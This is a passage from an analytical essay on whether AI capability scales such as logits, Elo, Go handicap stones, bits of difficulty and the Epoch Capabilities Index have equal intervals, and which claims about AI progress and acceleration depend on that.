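Go players have an older way of measuring a gap in strength, which is to count the extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to have an equal chance of winning. This is close to the operation Stevens wanted for an interval scale, since two gaps are equal if the same handicap makes up for each. This test depends only on which matches are even, so the shape of the success curve doesn't matter.

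European Go ratings are based on this unit. Ranks run from 20 kyu up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and each rank is worth 100 rating points, or about one stone. A 20 kyu player is rated 100, a 1 dan player 2100, and a 7 dan player 2700.

Equal steps in stones turn out to be very unequal in logits. Under the formula that the European Go Database describes, which the federation used until 2021, the weaker player wins with probability

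1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where D is the rating gap and a falls from 200 for a 20 kyu player to 70 for a 7 dan. The chance of beating someone one rank stronger therefore falls from 38% to 19%. In 2020 a commission of the European Go Federation compared the formula with twenty years of results and recommended a new one. One of its members, Dave de Vos, who posts as gennan, explained it in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. It converts each rating to a position in logits,

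B = −6 × ln(3200 − rating)

and then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. The usual Elo formula would require B to rise in a straight line with the rating, but here it rises faster and faster. The commission called its constants interim recommendations, and jlt and gennan's later posts in the same discussion include the announcement that a revised formula came into use in April 2021.

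The table converts a gap of one rank into ordinary Elo points. The last column uses the recommended formula with 3300 instead of 3200 and 7 instead of 6, to show how much the conversion depends on the assumed top rating.

| Weaker player | Formula used until 2021 | Recommended in 2020 (top 3200) | Variant (top 3300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu (100) | 87 | 34 | 39 |
| 10 kyu (1100) | 116 | 51 | 57 |
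| 1 dan (2100) | 174 | 99 | 106 |
| 7 dan (2700) | 248 | 233 | 222 |
| Rating of 3000 | 248 | 722 | 493 |

Under the recommended formula, one stone is worth about seven times as many Elo points at 7 dan as at 20 kyu, so ratings based on stones and ratings based on log-odds cannot both have equal intervals in the same sense. According to the database, stronger players are more consistent, so the same advantage on the board decides more of their games. This is another form of Michell's point about error, since a one-stone gap is larger in logits when performances vary less.

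In chess, Elo gaps shrink near perfect play, but in Go the Elo gap per stone grows without limit. B goes to infinity as a rating approaches 3200, so the recommended formula puts its top rating eleven stones above 1 dan but infinitely many logits above every lower rating. Human results provide little evidence about that part of the curve. The last two columns differ by less than 15% up to 7 dan, but at 3000 a single stone is worth 722 points in one and 493 in the other.

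Handicap stones might not add up either. If they do, and Ann needs three stones against Ben and Ben needs two against Carla, then Ann should need about five against Carla. The rating system assumes this when it counts a handicap of H stones as 100 × (H − ½) points. According to gennan, preliminary statistics from handicap games agreed fairly well with the ranks, with an average error of not much more than one rank, but he cautioned that the database held few such games. The check is also partly circular, because new players enter the system at the rank they declare, which often comes from handicap games at their club.

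Above the human range, strength differences in stones have so far mostly been calculated with the formula. In the 2017 post *Revised European go ratings*, gennan converted the Elo ratings that DeepMind had published for AlphaGo into ranks. The version named after Fan Hui came out at 7 professional dan and the one named after Lee Sedol at 12, although professional ranks stop at 9. These figures depend on the curve chosen for the top of the scale. A more direct method would be to have a strong program give handicap stones to an older version of itself, adjusting the number until they won equally often. This would extend the stone as a unit above the human range without any assumption about odds.

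### Move quality and the rating of a perfect player

Regan has tried to find the top of the chess scale by measuring how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice and how much value they lose on average. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), from his University at Buffalo seminar, reports that both measures were close to linear in Elo in games from January 2025. Straight lines were clearly the better fit for both only in that month's data, and he left the conclusion open to revision.

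If the lines are straight, one can extend them to a perfect grade and read off the rating. They give very different answers.

| Grade and data | Rating at the chosen standard |
|---|---|
| Matching the engine on 100% of moves | above 5000 |
| Matching it on 75% of moves | between 3500 and 4000 |
| No value given away, straight line, July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| No value given away, curved line, January 2025 | about 3500 |
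| No value given away, online blitz games, Chess.com ratings | above 4600 |

Regan prefers the 75% standard to the 100% one because leading engines agree with each other on the best move only about three-quarters of the time. He also thinks the online figure may correspond to about 3800, because those games are faster and Chess.com's ratings are higher than FIDE's.

The first and third rows can't both be right. A player who always chose the engine's first move would have zero error by the engine's own evaluation, and would be rated above 5000 on one line and 3193 on the other. At least one of the lines must bend above the human range, even if both are straight within it. Regan would not rely on either line that far up. The engine that graded the moves ran with limited time and depth, which he equates to a strength of 3100 to 3200, and he considers his measurements mostly noise above 3100.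 A rating of 3193 is therefore about what one would expect for a player who always agreed with that engine.

Regan has a separate argument that doesn't use move grades. He defines a player as top-class if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent. No opponent can then average more than 75% against it, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines meet this standard in slow games, provided they vary their play a little so that nobody can prepare for a known mistake. If Stockfish 17 meets it, perfect play is at most about 200 points higher, in the 3800s.

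The argument limits the Elo points that remain, but we can infer little from it about how much better an engine can become. Because of draw compression, an engine that starts 191 points below perfect play could cut its rate of losing errors a thousandfold and still gain no more than 191 points. The limit applies to direct matches, but the gap could be larger on a rating list that links two players through others, if results don't add along the chain.

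### Difficulty in bits

All these checks start from players' results. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead calculates a problem's difficulty before any of the models under test has tried it. The problems are sequences with a hidden rule. Whoever writes the rule already knows the answer, and so can produce and check problems that none of those models can solve.

The measure is based on a search procedure described by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It tries every possible program and gives more running time to the short ones. If a program of ℓ bits produces the answer in τ steps, the search finds it within about

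2^ℓ × τ

steps. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives ℓ + log2(τ), which is the difficulty in bits. One more bit doubles the limit on the search.

Hernández-Orallo replaces the computer in this definition with a language model and the programs with hints in plain English. A hint's length in bits depends on how probable the model finds it after seeing the sequence:

difficulty = −log2 P(hint, given the sequence) + log2(tokens the model uses)

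Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes. The hint must be good enough for the model to continue the sequence correctly, and the difficulty is the lowest total over all such hints.

One sequence in the test begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. After thirteen terms, four tastes have appeared, and the next term is the fifth, umami. Without a hint, the reference model Qwen3-14B started the tastes again at "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. Qwen gave that phrase a probability of about one in three billion, or 31.6 bits, and then used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits. The sequence's difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits.

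An automated pipeline produced 151 sequences, and another language model followed the rules consistently for 107 of them. Hernández-Orallo then removed sequences whose visible terms also fitted a different rule of similar length that continued them differently, leaving 71. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of these when given a suitable hint, and only those 51 count as certified. The method therefore needs a solver, but the solver gets a hint and can be much weaker than the models under test.

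Twelve language models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried three times to give the next five terms of each sequence without hints. The rank correlation between difficulty in bits and average accuracy was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67).

| Difficulty in bits | Sequences | Accuracy, all twelve models | Accuracy, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
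| 50 to 100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 to 150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150 to 190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, the fitted success rate falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these points the model's supra-intelligence window, and it contains only ten sequences. Across those ten, 27% of the model's attempts were correct, and it solved two of the sequences on most attempts. With so few sequences, its true success rate in the window could still be above one-third.

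### Whether the bits are evenly spaced

Hernández-Orallo proposes that bits form a ratio scale, with a true zero as well as equal intervals. The correlation of −0.79 can't support this proposal, because it is calculated only from ranks. Squaring every difficulty, or taking its logarithm, would leave the correlation unchanged.

The fitted curves allow a better comparison with logits. A fall in success rate from two-thirds to one-third is a drop of 1.39 logits. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, this takes an extra 35 bits, from 59 to 94. For GPT-5.6 Sol it takes an extra 61, from 129 to 190. One logit is therefore worth about 25 bits for the first model and 44 for the second. The ratios between the two bit values are much closer, at 1.59 for the first model and 1.47 for the second. Across the ten models that remain after excluding the two smallest, whose abilities are near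 zero, the ratio ranges from 1.42 to 1.59, while the difference ranges from 35 to 63 bits.

The results thus fit equal ratios of bits better than equal differences, much as METR's curve for AI agents uses the logarithm of task length. If equal ratios are the right measure, going from 50 to 100 bits would raise difficulty as much as going from 190 to 380, rather than from 190 to 240. With only 51 sequences, the slopes are rough and the comparison is suggestive at best. It does show that anyone who wants equal intervals in both bits and logits would have a problem.

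Bits also can't be taken literally as the compute a model needs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 44 bits per logit would mean a search had to be about 18 trillion times longer to offset one logit. In Jones's Hex experiments, one logit corresponded to 2.2 times the training compute. Although the tasks are very different, a gap this large suggests that language models don't find the rules by anything like Levin's search. Hernández-Orallo leaves a comparison with the actual resources used to train and run models to future work.

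He tested the ratio-scale claim by comparing three reference models. If bits have a true zero, changing the reference model should only change the unit. The results for the twelve models fit this prediction fairly well. Their abilities were about 1.46 times as large under the smaller Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, and about the same under Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning as under Qwen3-14B. Straight lines through the origin fitted nearly as well as lines with a free intercept.

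This is evidence for a common zero, but it doesn't test whether the intervals are equal. If every ability under one reference model is 1.46 times its value under another, then the squares of those abilities are also proportional, with a factor of 2.13, and so are the square roots. All three scales would pass the same proportionality check, even though each spaces the models differently.

Changing the reference model can reverse the order of difficulty of individual sequences. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning certified 28 sequences in common. One has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen and 103 under Phi, because Qwen continued it without a hint and Phi needed one. Another has a difficulty of 97 bits under Qwen and 12 under Phi. The second is therefore 85 bits harder than the first under Qwen and 91 bits easier under Phi. Specific objectivity fails again here, this time across reference models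 rather than solvers, and no conversion factor can correct for it. In theory, switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be as large as the program needed to translate between them, so the bound is of little help on a scale that ends at 380 bits.

The measured values are also upper bounds. A search through possible hints can miss a shorter one, so a sequence may be easier for the reference model than its measured value indicates, but never harder. Subtracting one upper bound from another therefore gives no bound on the true gap. For example, the six strongest models solved two sequences measured at 237 and 242 bits on 78% and 61% of attempts, respectively, far above the average for that part of the scale. The hints for these sequences had to spell out lists that Qwen3-14B couldn't recall, and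 a longer search had already lowered both values.

Searching for longer, or taking the lowest value from several reference models, should reduce these errors. For the 62 sequences that at least one of the three reference models certified, using the lowest value gave the same correlation of −0.79. But neither Qwen3-8B nor Phi-4-reasoning could solve the ten sequences above 190 bits, even with hints, so every interval in that part of the scale depends on Qwen3-14B alone.

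## Which claims about AI depend on equal intervals

Comparisons with time, compute, handicap stones and bits have not settled whether logits are equally spaced, but many conclusions about AI don't depend on the answer. A claim depends only on order if it would still hold after any monotone transformation of the scale, with the success curves redrawn to match, as in Van der Linden's argument; otherwise, it depends on equal intervals.

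| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One model is stronger than another | Order |
| The test problems were harder than anything in training | Order |
| A model will solve 30% of a new set of problems | The right success curve |
| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | Equal intervals |
| Accuracy falls by five percentage points per logit between training and test problems | Equal intervals |
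| The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Equal intervals |

Even claims about order assume that the same problems are harder for every solver, and this assumption fails when slopes differ enough. Predictions of success rates depend on the link function, mostly in the tails.

Order is also enough to compare two gaps when one contains the other. If three problems have difficulties of 1, 2 and 5, the gap from the first to the third is larger than the gap from the first to the second on any scale that keeps their order.

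### How a speed-up can become a slowdown

Suppose the best model's ability is 0, 1 and 2.2 logits at three dates a year apart. Replacing each ability with ln(1 + ability) keeps the models in the same order.

| Date | Ability in logits | Gain over the year | ln(1 + ability) | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | 0 | |
| One year later | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two years later | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 0.47 |

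Progress in the second year was 20% faster in logits but 32% slower on the other scale. If the logit scale is an interval scale, the ratio of the two gains is fixed at 1.2. If it is only ordinal, neither description is better.

Education researchers have run into this problem with real data. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied reading scores from two surveys of American children. On the published scales, the gap between black and white pupils grew during the first years of school. Plausible alternative scales that kept the pupils in the same order reversed this growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that all of the growth up to first grade, and some between first and third grade, probably came from the choice of scale.

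The gap between two groups of AI models raises the same difficulty when measured in points, but not when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 140.6 in July 2025, about seven months after the best models had passed that level. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after the best models had passed that level. Apart from measurement error, the shorter lag depends only on the dates and on which models scored higher. The gap in points to the best model also shrank, from 6.9 to 5.2, but the two gaps lie on different parts of the scale, so comparing them requires equal intervals.

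### What a point on the Epoch index means

Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of questions and capability in place of ability. Epoch fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Based on the capabilities that Ho and colleagues published for those two models, ten points add about 0.42 logits to a model's score on a benchmark with a slope of 1, enough to raise it from 50% to 60%. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, the same ten points would raise it from 50% to 89%.

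Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that the modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, as they do for IQ. They do, but how much freedom those assumptions leave is an empirical question.

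Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. On that line, going from 85% to 95% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%, whereas on the logistic curve it takes three times as much. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. We therefore can't tell from these data which curve has the right spacing. The two curves may still produce similar overall capability scales, because each model is tested on several benchmarks and is in the middle of the curve on some of them.

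Averaging over questions can also distort the spacing between scores. Suppose every question on a benchmark follows the Rasch model, half with difficulty 0 and half with difficulty 6. Raising a solver's ability from 2 to 3 adds only 0.20 to the logit of its average score, while raising it from 7 to 8 adds 0.90. If this were the only benchmark, the index would treat the second improvement as more than four times as large. Using many benchmarks reduces this unevenness, but the spacing still depends partly on which questions the designers wrote.

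The relative size of the jumps between OpenAI's GPT models can depend heavily on the scale's spacing. In an analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, in the units used before Epoch rescaled the index. The later jump is about 1.6 times the earlier one, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. The scale could also be responsible, since taking the logarithm of each capability makes the jumps nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. There is no special reason to prefer the logarithm, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, but it keeps the models in the same order and can fit the benchmark scores just as well.

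### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the speed of progress. In their best-fitting trend, the yearly gain of the leading models nearly doubles in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units. However, their method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI later reported a similar change on the index, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

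If a point gained after April 2024 represents on average 53% as much as a point gained before it, 15 new points are worth 8 old ones and there was no acceleration. The scale would have to be heavily distorted for that to be true, so the claim is much more robust than a claim of a 20% speed-up would be. But a distortion that large is possible. On the ten-step problem discussed earlier, one unit of step ability added 3.84 logits for weak solvers and 1.05 for strong ones.

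Epoch AI also compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best non-reasoning models have gained 6. In Epoch's table, the leading non-reasoning models range from 126 to 138, and the leading reasoning models from 137 to 162. If both groups had crossed the same part of the scale, comparing how long each took would require only that the scale rank models correctly. Because their ranges barely overlap, comparing their yearly gains assumes that a point above 137 is the same size as a point below it.

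Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, a mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch tried eight trend curves and four ways of selecting the data, and its main conclusions held across the four selections. None of these checks changed the spacing of the scales. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon because this makes progress look roughly linear, which is sensible for forecasting but gives no independent reason to think the steps are equal.

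The leading score on the index rose steadily from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, which is 14.8 points a year over the first period and 14.9 over the second. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rule held throughout, the time horizon in hours grew about six times as fast in the second period as in the first, even though the score rose at almost the same rate in both.

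A claim about time horizons can avoid assuming equal intervals of difficulty if it is stated in hours and months. For example, Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. This finding depends on reliable estimates of how long the tasks take people, but it doesn't require each doubling to represent an equal increase in difficulty.

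The speed of progress now also matters for company policy. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. One condition is that overall capabilities are improving, or will improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

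After an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, even a small distortion of the scale matters. If points at the top are worth 10% less than points lower down, a measured factor of 2 becomes 1.8. Outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis on other scales because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

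Progress in training methods can be measured with or without equal intervals. Ho and colleagues first fitted straight lines relating capability to the logarithm of training compute, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate depends on equal intervals. They also searched for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, treating models in the same narrow band of capability as matched. This method needs little more than the order of the models by capability, and it gave a median reduction of about tenfold a year. But individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable because it leaves so few models to compare.

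### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Kordi and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in a late-2025 study. They trained language models on one of ten equal-sized difficulty bins and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less on bins further away. On distant bins, it sometimes made the model less accurate.

That last result depends only on order, because a fall in accuracy is a fall on any scale. The shrinking benefit is harder to interpret because the bins start from different accuracies. A gain of four percentage points is worth 0.16 logits if accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, but 1.65 logits if it rises from 95% to 99%. The choice between percentage points and logits can therefore change which bin appears to have benefited more from training.

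We can avoid this by keeping the test bin fixed and varying the training bin. The starting accuracy is then always the same, so the training bins rank in the same order whether we measure gains in percentage points or logits. If training on bin 4 helps more on bin 8 than training on bin 1 does, the nearer bin was the better choice on any scale. But if training on bin 6 helps more on bin 8 than training on bin 10 does, we can't conclude that skills transfer better from easy to hard problems than from hard to easy ones, because bins 6 and 10 are both two ranks from bin 8 but one may be much further from it in difficulty.

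Some researchers calculate how fast accuracy falls as difficulty rises. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sorted students' answers into five bins by how hard they were for language models to grade, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against bin number. This treats the bins as evenly spaced. If the difficulties follow a normal curve and the bins are equal in size, the gaps between the average difficulties of neighboring bins are 0.87, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.87 standard deviations. The slope of the line depends on the spacing, and a comparison of two models' slopes might too. The finding that accuracy drops sharply in the hardest bins holds whatever the spacing. On one set of answers, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67.2% correctly in the fourth bin and 12.9% in the fifth.

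Switching to logits would bring in other assumptions. Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model, which has no floor for lucky guesses, while *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), an earlier set of difficulty ratings, used a version with one. Suppose a model answers 50% of one set of four-option questions correctly and 30% of another. The two sets are 0.85 logits apart without a floor and 1.95 logits apart with a floor of 25%. The loss of accuracy per logit would therefore be more than twice as high without the floor, although the order of the sets is the same.

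Equal intervals would still help in comparing earlier studies, which disagreed about whether training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones. Many of these studies split their problems into only two or three difficulty levels, and the gap between easy and hard may have been slight in one study and much larger in another. Ranks within separate benchmarks can't show whether the studies really conflict, but a shared interval scale could.

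### General Elo and task Elo

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, relate a language model's general strength to its strength at one particular game. They measure general strength mainly by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their curve has three pieces:

task Elo = E₁, if general Elo is at most g₁

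task Elo = E₁ + α × (general Elo − g₁), between g₁ and g₂

task Elo = E₂, if general Elo is at least g₂

Below g₁ a model is too weak to play the game, and above g₂ extra general strength no longer helps. In between, each point of general Elo adds α points of task Elo. Engels and colleagues use a straight line there for simplicity and note that the true relationship may be curved.

The two flat ends would stay flat under any monotone transformation of either scale, because equal task ratings stay equal, but the straight middle may not stay straight. Suppose the slope α is 1 between general ratings of 1000 and 1400. If we compress the upper 200 points of general Elo into 100, the slope stays 1 in the lower part and becomes 2 in the upper part. A forecast that extends the line to stronger models therefore assumes that the two Elo scales keep the same spacing relative to each other.

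Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The language models wrote programs to play it, and the results roughly followed the three pieces, with a flat top once the models had found the winning strategy. Programs that all play perfectly are equally good at the game, so the flat top is real, but it could appear to begin too early. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the programs take turns going first, Elo gaps shrink near perfect play, as they do in Hex, so the curve could look flat while programs are still becoming more reliable.

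### Trying more than one scale

Anyone who makes a claim that needs equal intervals can repeat the analysis with different link functions. The logistic curve, the normal curve and the straight line with limits are natural choices for benchmark scores, as is the complementary log-log for tasks with many steps. If progress sped up under all of them, the claim no longer depends on choosing the logit. Fitting more trend curves on the same scale doesn't test whether the claim depends on that scale. An exponential trend in hours is a straight line in the logarithm of hours, so the same history looks like acceleration only when plotted in hours.

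Changing the link function tests only some of the ways the scale could be stretched, so it also helps to report how much distortion would reverse the conclusion, as with the 53% figure for the Epoch index. Readers can then compare that amount with the distortion they consider plausible. A claim that fails if points at the top are worth 5% less deserves far less confidence than one that holds until they are worth half as much.

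Logit differences are easier to judge alongside success rates. A gain of 1.2 logits could mean that a model went from solving 50% of problems to solving 77%, or that its failures fell from 18 per thousand to 5.5. A reader can't tell which from the logit gain alone, and the second improvement might matter more in an aircraft and less in a homework assistant.

A chart should also show where the data end. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them and most results fall on the flat part of the curve. For its indexes of particular skills, such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant benchmarks. A chart of any difficulty scale could apply the same rule and use a dashed line where the spacing comes from the curve alone rather than from observed successes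 and failures.

### The case for a conventional scale

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the scale as a useful convention. Ten points wouldn't need to represent the same amount of capability everywhere, as long as the scores helped predict things people care about. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) judges capability estimates partly by this standard. Kearns compared how well two statistical models' estimates predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit, and preferred the model that predicted better.

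The Epoch index does reasonably well by this standard. Ho and colleagues found that a linear fit to the index's capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This tests more than whether the two measures rank models in the same order, because a badly stretched index would not have a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of hours. The result supports using the index to forecast time horizons over the range of models tested, but it doesn't show that either scale has equal steps of difficulty.

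A convention also makes some claims about acceleration easy to check. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the leading models' capabilities from September 2024 and found that the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. That result holds on their scale whatever its true spacing. But a straight-line forecast on another scale might have been right, so the result doesn't establish that capability itself grew faster.

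An agreed convention may be enough for a company's safety threshold. If the company fixes the benchmarks, the link function and the baseline period in advance, "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, and an outside evaluator can check whether the threshold has been met. If the company chooses them after seeing the results, it can move an estimate of 1.9 to either side of the threshold without changing the data.
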